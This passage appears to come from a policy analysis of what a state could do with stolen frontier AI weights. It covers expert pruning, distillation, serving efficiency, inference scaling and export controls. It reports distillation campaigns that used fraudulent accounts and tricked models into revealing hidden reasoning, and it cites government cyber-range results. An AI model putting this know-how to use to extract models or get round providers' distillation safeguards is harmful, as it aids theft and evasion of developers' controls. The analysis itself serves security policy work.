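An expert that receives an average weight of 0.3 and produces outputs of size 10 scores about 3. One with a weight of 0.05 and outputs of size 8 scores 0.4, so it is among the first to be deleted. *REAP the Experts* argues that deleting experts works better than merging similar ones, because a merged model can no longer adjust each expert's contribution separately. It claims "remarkably high accuracy" across a wide range of tasks and recommends the method for specialised models on limited hardware.

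The sample text determines what the model keeps. If the sample contains no Arabic or no chemistry, the scores can't show which experts the model uses for those subjects. This matters less to a thief who wants the model for one purpose, such as finding software vulnerabilities, than to one who wants all of its abilities.

Removing experts saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) explains that the router still picks the same number of experts for each token, but from a shorter list. Deleting half of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts would cut its weights from 671 to about 344 gigabytes. On the sixteen H100s, that would make room for 1.5 times as many conversations, about the same gain as storing all the weights in 4 bits. It would also halve the batch needed to use the experts efficiently, which helps a holder with few chips.

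### What the student loses

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for two large models and their students. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from R1, and Alibaba distilled Qwen3-30B from its larger Qwen3 models:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Its 32B student | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 81.5 | 70.9 |
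| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 80.8 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
| General knowledge, English | 92.9 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 82.7 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 71.9 |
| Using software tools | 56.9 | 53.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 |

R1's student model did much worse on unfamiliar problems. It scored 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024 and 20 points below on AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025, after DeepSeek had published both models. The 2025 exam may have been harder, since R1's score also fell, but the student's fell more than twice as far. When the 2024 problems were translated into other languages, R1's score dropped by 6 points and the student's by 28.

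In other languages, Alibaba's student stayed much closer to its larger model's performance than DeepSeek's did, even though it uses only about 3 billion active parameters to the larger model's 22 billion. DeepSeek's student is dense and uses 32 billion, almost as many as R1, so it saves memory but little arithmetic. Good training can therefore matter more than size. Alibaba had trained its students' base models on 119 languages and added the on-policy stage, while DeepSeek's student was trained only on R1's written answers.

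Both students lost more on regional knowledge than on general knowledge in English. More distillation may not fix this. Thinking Machines Lab explains that on-policy distillation chooses among things the student might already write, so it can't supply a fact the student has never encountered. The holder would have to teach such facts with ordinary training text, and a small model has less room to store them.

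The gap also grows with text length. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long documents, Qwen3-30B scored 1 point below Qwen3-235B with 4,000 tokens of text and 11 points below it with 128,000. Neither RULER nor the tool-use test resembles an agent working for hours on one project, so the loss on such work could be larger.

A student model can outperform its much larger teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation, outscored its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With the standard form, the student's performance collapsed partway through training and never reached the teacher's.

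A holder can give routine work to the student and hard work to the original. If the student handles 80 per cent of the tokens at a fifth of the cost, the total falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 36 per cent of the cost of using the original alone, a 2.8-fold saving. The hard 20 per cent accounts for more than half of the remaining cost, which limits the savings from making the student even cheaper.

### How long small models take to catch up

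In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Qwen3-30B from July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's broad index, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52. On GPQA Diamond, though, the small model scored 71 and o1 scored 75. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to benchmarks.

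That comparison is now more than a year old. Epoch AI estimated that, since January 2026, open-weight models of any size have lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025. The larger open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so the newer figures don't update the estimate for gaming chips.

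Distilling a stolen model into a smaller one would be worthwhile only if the result outperformed the small models that anyone can download. It might well do so, because the thief could train it using a model that the public can't study as closely, but no published experiment has tested this with a current frontier model.

### Distilling through a paid interface

Developers who distil a closed model through a paid interface usually see only the text it produces, and many American companies hide their models' reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Chinese developers have tricked models into revealing this reasoning. These developers have also used American models to write training problems, clean data and grade their own models' work.

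In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek focused on reasoning and grading, while Moonshot and MiniMax targeted software agents. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the example answers used to train DeepSeek-R1 amounted to 6.4 billion tokens.

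Anthropic responded by adding software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, tightening identity checks and trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Just Security doubts that such defences can stop a determined developer, since the operators replaced banned accounts within hours. The operators also spread their requests across several companies' services, so no single company could see the whole campaign.

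It is unclear how much the campaigns improved Chinese models. CNAS explains that measuring this would mean training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, which outsiders can't do. It argues that the companies wouldn't have made such an effort for nothing, but their effort is weak evidence of how much they benefited.

Later reports suggest the defences had some effect. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carried a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead.

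Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design, but that denial didn't cover the later claim about delays. The sources were anonymous, and new American limits on rented chips were also threatening both companies' schedules, so it is unclear from the reports how much of any delay the safeguards caused.

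Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that safeguards against distillation mainly slow post-training, while limits on computing power have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Stealing the weights would remove the safeguards against distillation. The developer could no longer block the thief's accounts or hide the model's reasoning, and the thief could train a smaller model on the stolen model's full output probabilities and have the stolen model score the smaller one's outputs.

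To train a smaller model from a stolen one, the thief would have to run the stolen model on its own chips. CNAS points out that when Chinese developers distil a model through a paid interface, that work happens in American data centres. Generating 400 billion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would occupy 1,000 H100s for about four days at the average speed of DeepSeek's service, or about six weeks if the model needed ten times as much computing to run. The thief would also need chips to train the new model. GLM-5.5 reportedly has about 3 trillion parameters, and the stolen weights wouldn't provide the computing to pre-train a model of that size. A thief could skip pre-training by using the stolen model directly, but would then need enough computing to run the full model.

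## What do the savings add up to on the same weights and chips?

Two series of tests come close to isolating the effect of better serving software, because they run the same model on the same type of chip at different dates. About every six months, the industry consortium MLCommons publishes MLPerf Inference results, which companies produce on their own systems under common rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched the other series, now called InferenceX, in October 2025. Chen, Patel and Nishball explained in *InferenceMAX* (2025) that it was meant to keep up with software that changes every day.

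### Old and new results compared

MLPerf tests each model in two main ways. In the "server" test, requests arrive at random and the system must answer within a time limit. In the "offline" test, all requests are available at the start and only total output counts.

| Model | Chip | Test or speed per user | Period | Gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | B200 | 50 tokens a second | Six weeks to June 2026 | 1.7-fold | About 100 |
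| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | GB300 | 40 tokens a second, no drafter | April to June 2026 | 2.1-fold | Over 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | B200 | Best case among several speeds | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2-fold | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | MLPerf server | Six months to April 2026 | 2.8-fold | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | MLPerf offline | Six months to April 2026 | 1.7-fold | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | MLPerf server | Six months to April 2026 | 1.5-fold | 2.3 |
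| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | MLPerf offline | Six months to April 2026 | 1.2-fold | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | H100 | MLPerf, best case | Year to April 2025 | 1.5-fold | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | H200 | Single server, all speeds | October 2025 to February 2026 | None | 1 |

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives the GB300's MLPerf scores, and NVIDIA reports the H100's gain. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the H200 result and the B200's gain on DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the B200 figure comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), and the GB300 figure comes from PyTorch.

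The yearly factors assume that each rate lasts for a full year, but the largest rates can't last that long. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was new in April 2026, so engineers were still fixing obvious inefficiencies. The GB300 was also new when NVIDIA submitted its first MLPerf results. Gains on the H100 and H200, which were established chips with mature software, ranged from no improvement to 1.5-fold a year.

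For DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300, much of the server gain came from losing less output to the need for quick replies. Server output rose from half of offline output to 82 per cent of it. The 1.7-fold offline gain is a better guide to the savings for a holder of the weights who can wait for answers.

### Do the gains slow down?

The GB300's later results suggest that the gains shrink over time. NVIDIA listed 2.49 million tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on 288 of these chips. Another version of NVIDIA's table, which includes the newer Vera Rubin chips, lists 2.71 million for the same number of GB300s, 9 per cent more. If the tables cover successive MLPerf rounds, the gain fell from 68 per cent in one half-year to 9 per cent in the next.

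Patel and colleagues say the H200's performance stayed flat because its software was close to the chip's theoretical peak from the start. But they found steady gains on Hopper chips running the newer gpt-oss-120b.

Progress on older chips can also come in bursts. Most of the H100's gain on Llama 2 70B came in the year's last MLPerf round, when its server score rose 44 per cent. xpu.pub (2025) suggested that NVIDIA made the effort because it expected competing results from AMD. A flat score may therefore mean that nobody tried to improve it, and a country short of chips would have a strong reason to try.

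Still, 1.5-fold a year is half the 3-fold rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices. At 1.5-fold a year, the holder in the earlier example would need almost six years to match the number of copies the developer's side could run at the start.

### Why published speedups can't be multiplied

Suppose the holder runs Qwen-2.5 72B on an H100 and adopts two methods: storing weights in 4.5 bits instead of 8, and drafting four tokens at a time with an 80 per cent acceptance rate. As in the earlier examples, the calculation ignores caches and drafting time:

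| Method | Tokens per second, 1 user | Gain | Tokens per second, 128 users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 | | 6,000 | |
| 4.5-bit weights | 83 | 1.8-fold | 10,600 | 1.8-fold |
| Drafting four tokens | 156 | 3.4-fold | 9,200 | 1.6-fold |
| Both | 278 | 6.0-fold | 9,200 | 1.6-fold |

With one user, the gains multiply because the chip spends nearly all its time reading weights. Quantization makes each read shorter, and drafting gets more tokens from each read. With 128 users, the two methods together are slower than quantization alone, although multiplying their separate gains would predict a 2.8-fold gain. Reading the weights takes 12 milliseconds per pass, while checking five positions for every user takes 47 milliseconds of arithmetic. Quantization can't shorten that arithmetic because the H100 has no 4-bit circuits. Drafting one token instead of four would raise the combined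 gain to 2.1-fold, which is still less than the product of the two separate gains.

Software can also prevent methods from working well together. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X performed well with some methods alone but poorly when it combined 4-bit numbers, separate chips for prefill and decode, and experts spread across many chips. In theory, the combination should have beaten a single server.

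Savings depend on how fast a service sends tokens to each user and how many requests it handles at once. On the GB300, Patel and colleagues found that a drafter cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens when each user received 150 tokens a second. Without a drafter, the chips could reach that speed only with very small batches. This 21-fold saving wouldn't apply to a service running at 20 tokens a second. In SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4*, one software update raised output by 79 per cent with four simultaneous requests but by only 3 per cent with 64.

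The fivefold gain for DeepSeek-V4 Pro mentioned earlier included the addition of a drafter. When both versions had a drafter, PyTorch found a gain of only 2.6-fold. The fivefold cost reduction that NVIDIA advertised for gpt-oss-120b over two months also included a new drafter, which alone tripled throughput. Multiplying either fivefold gain by the benefit of a drafter would count the drafter twice.

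### What the original developer has already saved

A technique that saves money compared with an unoptimised model may save nothing compared with the developer's own service, which may already use it. Patel and colleagues say that the top AI companies already combine 4-bit numbers, separate chips for prefill and decode, and experts spread across many chips. The companies rarely publish details, but they have an obvious financial reason to use these techniques.

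A thief who took only the weights would have to rebuild this service before improving on it, so even matching the SGLang team's fivefold gain on DeepSeek-V3, described earlier, might only let the thief catch up with the stolen model's developer.

The public software for DeepSeek-V4 took thousands of hours of engineering, according to Shan and colleagues, and even experienced teams made serious mistakes. One part of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving program was written for token representations of 4,096 numbers, but DeepSeek-V4 Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch instead of fixing the cause. The program then ran without crashing but produced invalid answers, which nobody noticed for about a week. A thief could look for such errors by comparing the stolen model's answers with those from the developer's public service, but only if the developer has released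 the model.

Moving to unfamiliar chips can be even harder. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI355X at first produced 20 tokens a second per chip with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and 2,256 after 26 days. AMD's engineers got this speedup mainly by replacing generic code with code written for the chip. They could learn from the model's published design and other teams' working software, which a thief might not have.

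Huawei's Ascend 950DT could run DeepSeek-V4 efficiently on the day the model was released, partly because DeepSeek had designed it with Huawei's chips in mind. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only NVIDIA's software was ready on the first day. An American developer wouldn't prepare its model for Huawei's chips, so a thief would need to do that work.

The stolen model could help with the programming. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that AI coding agents already speed up the tuning of serving software within known templates, though new designs still need experts. Rebuilding a service mostly delays the holder, because the software, once rebuilt, can run on any number of similar chips.

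### How many copies could 100,000 chips run?

The earlier estimate of 5.4 million running copies, based on DeepSeek's live service, already allows for prefill. At 1,850 tokens a second each, about 58 per cent of DeepSeek's chips were enough to write its output, which left 42 per cent to read prompts. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, the calculation is

100,000 × 0.58 × 1,850 ÷ 20 ≈ 5.4 million running copies

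Newer systems would need a similar split between prefill and decode chips for this mix of requests. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reports 26,000 input tokens a second per prefill chip and 13,000 output tokens a second per decode chip. DeepSeek's users sent about 1.6 new input tokens for every output token, so 56 per cent of the chips would handle decode.

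Other measurements of the same model give very different totals. The cloud company CoreWeave ran 16,384 requests at once on 68 GB200s, each receiving about 27 tokens a second. If one GB200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a fleet with the same total computing power would run about 13 million copies. But this was an MLPerf test of exam-style questions with short prompts, and export controls are meant to keep GB200s from the holder.

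SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* points to a much lower total. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, each chip produced 116 tokens a second, apparently counting only output, with each user receiving 30 tokens a second. At that rate, the fleet would run about 580,000 copies. The test didn't reuse saved caches, so the chips had to process eight prompt tokens for every token they generated. At DeepSeek's prefill speed, this extra processing alone would reduce the original estimate from 5.4 million copies to 2 million. Faster replies and less carefully tuned software may explain the rest of the gap.

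If the stolen model has ten times DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and takes ten times as long per token in both phases, the fleet can run 540,000 copies. It could run more if caches and network traffic grow less than tenfold. It could run fewer on older chips, because a model with ten times the total parameters also needs much larger groups of chips. SemiAnalysis notes that Hopper chips struggle to serve the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 at all.

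**Longer contexts.** In LMSYS's long-context test, each conversation reached 136,000 tokens and took up 4.8 gigabytes with an 8-bit cache. An H100 in a group of 72 has about 58 gigabytes for caches, enough for 12 such conversations, or about 10 with LMSYS's safety margin. A decode chip would therefore run about 10 copies at 20 tokens a second each, instead of 92.

The fleet's total also depends on how much text the chips must reprocess. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of coding agents, the median request had 140,000 input tokens, and chips could in theory reuse saved caches for about 99 per cent of those tokens. With that much reuse, DeepSeek's split between prefill and decode would be a reasonable guess for the fleet. If the chips instead had to process a new 128,000-token prompt for every 8,000-token answer, they would handle 16 input tokens per output token, and attention would make each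 input token take almost five times as much arithmetic as in a short prompt. About four-fifths of the fleet would then have to work on prefill.

| Assumption | Chips left for decode | Copies per decode chip | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 service | 58,000 | 92 | 5.4 million |
| Ten times the active parameters | 58,000 | 9 | 540,000 |
| 136,000-token conversations, caches reused | 58,000 | 10 | 580,000 |
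| 136,000-token conversations, prompts read afresh | 21,000 | 10 | 210,000 |

The number of copies the fleet can run depends most on how much text each copy has to keep in memory and reread. Across these cases, that changes the number up to 25-fold with the same model and chips, while a year of software improvements on an established chip adds at most about 50 per cent. The estimate of 5.4 million copies is therefore reasonable for a chat service, but the same fleet could run only a few hundred thousand agents that work through long documents or large codebases.

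## Does longer reasoning make chips decisive again?

A model often does better on a hard task if it writes more tokens before it finishes. Researchers call this inference-time scaling. It pulls against the savings described so far, which let each chip produce more tokens, because each task then uses more of them:

tasks finished per day = tokens the fleet produces per day ÷ tokens per task

If better software doubles a fleet's output but each task needs ten times as many tokens, the fleet finishes a fifth as many tasks as before. Longer conversations also reduce the number of copies the holder's 100,000 chips can run. In the earlier estimate, that number fell from 5.4 million to 580,000 for conversations of 136,000 tokens. If each job needed ten times the tokens and kept that much text in memory, the chips would finish about a ninetieth as many jobs.

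### Three ways to spend more on one task

A model can write a longer chain of thought, working through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI trained its o1 model, announced in September 2024, to do this. The extra text lets the model break a problem down, detect a mistake and try another approach.

Someone can also run several attempts at once and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

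1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 40 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can recognise the right answer, for example by running a program's tests. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a model that lacks the necessary idea will probably lack it every time.

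Agents can work for hours, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They can combine long reasoning with repeated attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models resubmit after a failure helped on most benchmarks, while the value of larger token budgets and parallel attempts varied by benchmark.

Extra chips speed up parallel attempts much more easily than a single line of reasoning. A chain of a million tokens takes 14 hours at 20 tokens a second, even if thousands of other chips are idle. At 125 tokens a second, a speed at which NVIDIA's cabinets of linked chips have an advantage, it takes a little over two hours. A developer with better-connected hardware can therefore do more long reasoning and finish it sooner.

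### What ten times the tokens buys

On many benchmarks, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens per task)

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times as many tokens. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read this slope from OpenAI's launch chart for o1. Spending 100 times as much computing on each problem raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, so b was about 30 points. Ord found a similar slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles for which the ARC Prize organisation plots scores against the cost of each task. According to Ord, that chart shows that o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

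This slope turns an advantage in chips into an advantage in ability, even when both sides have the same weights. Suppose the holder and the developer's side each have a million problems, and the developer's side has ten times the chips. It can use ten times as many tokens on each problem, so it scores 80 per cent where the holder scores 50. The holder can match that score by using as many tokens per problem, but then it can attempt only a tenth of the problems.

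The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect on newer models by estimating the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best recent models. At that rate, with ten times the tokens, a model can manage tasks about 4.5 times as long. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

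AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit.

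These budgets cost little. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A state that wants to attack a handful of networks with a stolen model can easily afford that, so longer reasoning does not make export controls more effective against small operations. The developer's tenfold advantage matters when there are many thousands of targets to attack or systems to defend.

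Mathematical research costs more per task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when Epoch AI assembled it in August 2026. A model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software setups. Astra solved five conjectures in total, and spending across all attempts came to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

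A billing error provides a cleaner comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so their software charged for it at an older model's rates. The attempts that ran out of money had actually used $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra solved a third problem for $405, but they left this solution out of the official score. Raising the limit from $300 to about $550 therefore raised the count from two to three. However, the software showed Astra more money remaining than it really had, which may have affected how it paced its work.

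Most of the extra spending achieved nothing. Epoch AI tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Astra solved one of the others in all six attempts, once for only $47. Astra tended to solve a problem cheaply or not at all, and more money made the difference for only a few.

| Test | Increase in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on a mathematics competition (2024) | 100-fold per problem | From 20 to 80 per cent |
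| AISI, length of cyber task | 20-fold per task | From about 2 hours to 14 |
| AISI, two software engineering benchmarks | 10-fold per task | About 25 per cent better |
| Epoch AI, Erdős conjectures | 11-fold in total | From 2 to 5 out of 68 |

Even the Erdős attempts would use little of a national fleet's capacity. If the whole $220,000 had been spent on renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have paid for 110,000 chip-hours, or just over an hour on the holder's 100,000 chips. The holder could work on a few very hard problems as intensively as the developer does, but not on every problem that its scientists, engineers and officials might want to solve.

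### Where more tokens stop helping

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Translating a document or summarising a meeting probably needs little reasoning too. If a holder mainly wants such work done, the chip shortage would limit how many users it can serve, but its answers would be about as good as the developer's.

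Weaker models can waste a large token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that substantially raising the token limit hardly improved the results of an anonymous "Model E" on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The model had run out of tokens on 81 per cent of the tasks it failed.

Even a capable model reaches a point where further spending is inefficient. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on its earlier tests, recommends tracking

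cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

With a very small compute budget, almost no attempts succeed, so each success takes a lot of compute. The compute needed per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the budget goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. A holder of the stolen model who is short of chips would want to stop near the lowest point. The developer's side could use a larger budget, but it would gain less from each extra chip, so part of a tenfold chip advantage would go to attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

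*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for the same flattening across many models. It grouped benchmark results by half-year of release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. The curves flattened in every period. Because the paper compared different models at each level, its result is weaker evidence than AISI's tests of what one model would do with more tokens. On most of the benchmarks, though, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time.

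AISI also found that newer models make better use of large token budgets. For models released over the past year, task length grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI allowed 50 million tokens than when it allowed 2.5 million. If that continues, chips will matter more for each new model a thief might steal. But better training can also achieve what a larger budget did not. The earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, with 100 million tokens, but the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

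### Does the extra cost last?

Ord argues that recent progress has come mainly from making models write more, which adds to the cost of every use. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, with the model it was probably built on. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. He credited that gap to better training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers:

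| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME competition | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens. The division is partly arbitrary, since reinforcement learning taught the model to use those tokens well. It is also based on one pair of models from 2024 and 2025.

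Ord expects the dependence on longer reasoning to grow. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that a 10,000-fold increase in computing for reinforcement learning achieves the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in computing for inference. The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training because developers had started from almost nothing. By the time xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025, it was using about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so every further tenfold increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run. Ord concluded that most of the remaining gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

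Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any given result falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI also considered Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning thin. He had taken the slopes from a handful of points on charts whose numbers OpenAI had mostly removed, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. Ord had also studied the cost of running agents on tasks of increasing length. Epoch AI objected that he had included only models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis didn't show how cheaply later models can do the same tasks.

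Epoch AI's reply is persuasive for customers, who can switch to GPT-5.2. But someone who had stolen o4-mini would still need about 43 million tokens to reach that score, unless they trained the model to reason more briefly. The Qwen model that learned a more concise style shows this is possible, but no one has published a test of how much a frontier model's reasoning can be shortened without hurting performance. The thief could also try to steal a newer model.

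Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two possible causes of a rising bill. The model may be doing larger jobs, which would also have taken a person longer, or it may be using more compute for a job of the same size. In the first case, the cost stays the same as a share of what a person would have charged. Only the second makes AI work more expensive relative to human work, and it can't go on indefinitely, because eventually hiring a person is cheaper. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. The article uses invented data to illustrate the distinction, so it clarifies what to measure but doesn't show whether that suspicion is correct.

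AISI has since provided some of the missing measurements. For 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, it compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any tested model needed. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. That fits Redwood Research's picture, in which larger jobs use tokens at a steady rate. However, AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise much more steeply, so the exact relationship remains uncertain.

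These two causes affect the holder differently. A ten-hour job occupies one running copy for ten times as long as a one-hour job, but the agent also does about ten times as much work. The count of running copies already includes this, so the move to long-running agents doesn't by itself make chips more important. Chips become more important when each unit of work takes more tokens than it used to. Ord showed that this happened with early reasoning models on examination questions, and the Erdős runs suggest that it still happens on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

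### Is a stolen model worth less?

Ord argues that longer reasoning makes theft somewhat less attractive, but he compares the stolen model with one that needs less reasoning. A rival short of chips would more likely compare the stolen model with its own weaker model, which may need even more tokens to reach the same result.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with a tenth of the computing needed 1.6 million. This is about 14 times as many, though he summarises the ratio as roughly 25. A better-trained model may use more chip time per token, which would offset some of the saving. Even so, a stolen frontier model could be valuable to a rival with few chips because it needs less reasoning.

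Ord also expects inference scaling to weaken export controls in one respect. A large training run needs its chips in one place, but inference can be spread across many sites run by many companies, which are harder for a government to monitor. There is a limit to how far inference can be spread out for a large sparse model, because it still needs groups of well-connected chips to run efficiently.

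### The argument over the H20

This shift towards inference drew attention to a gap in American export rules. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China with arithmetic slow enough to stay under limits that regulators had written with training in mind. Those limits didn't cover memory speed, which matters most when a model generates its answers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that this had become a serious mistake. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock. IFP warned that Chinese companies could use them to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and let finished models reason for longer. It recommended blocking the order and adding memory speed to the export rules.

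IFP described the H20 as 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference. According to *Ban the H20*, Somala's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the H20 reads its memory at 4 trillion bytes a second, about 19 per cent faster than the H100, so it generates text faster when a chip serves few users. But in the large-scale DeepSeek tests described earlier, each H20 produced only about a third as many tokens as an H100. Even at that rate, the order of 1.3 million H20s could run up to 46 million copies of DeepSeek-V3, if other chips processed the prompts.

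Somala also argued that efficient software could make up for the chip shortage. If China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as America. He based the 30-fold figure on DeepSeek-R1 costing about 27 times less than OpenAI's o1. But those are prices for two different models, and OpenAI's price included its profit margin. If both sides ran the same stolen model, most of that difference would disappear.

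Others at ChinaTalk thought longer reasoning strengthened the controls. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the host, Jordan Schneider, argued that countries would need far more chips if models thought for minutes or hours before answering, and Lennart Heim agreed. But Heim added that any given capability still gets cheaper over time, which makes it hard to base a security policy on keeping it out of reach. The historian Chris Miller raised a different doubt, noting that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. This suggested that Chinese companies either weren't short of chips or didn't have much demand for them. Those prices predate DeepSeek's R1 and the spread of software agents, so they are weak evidence about demand now.

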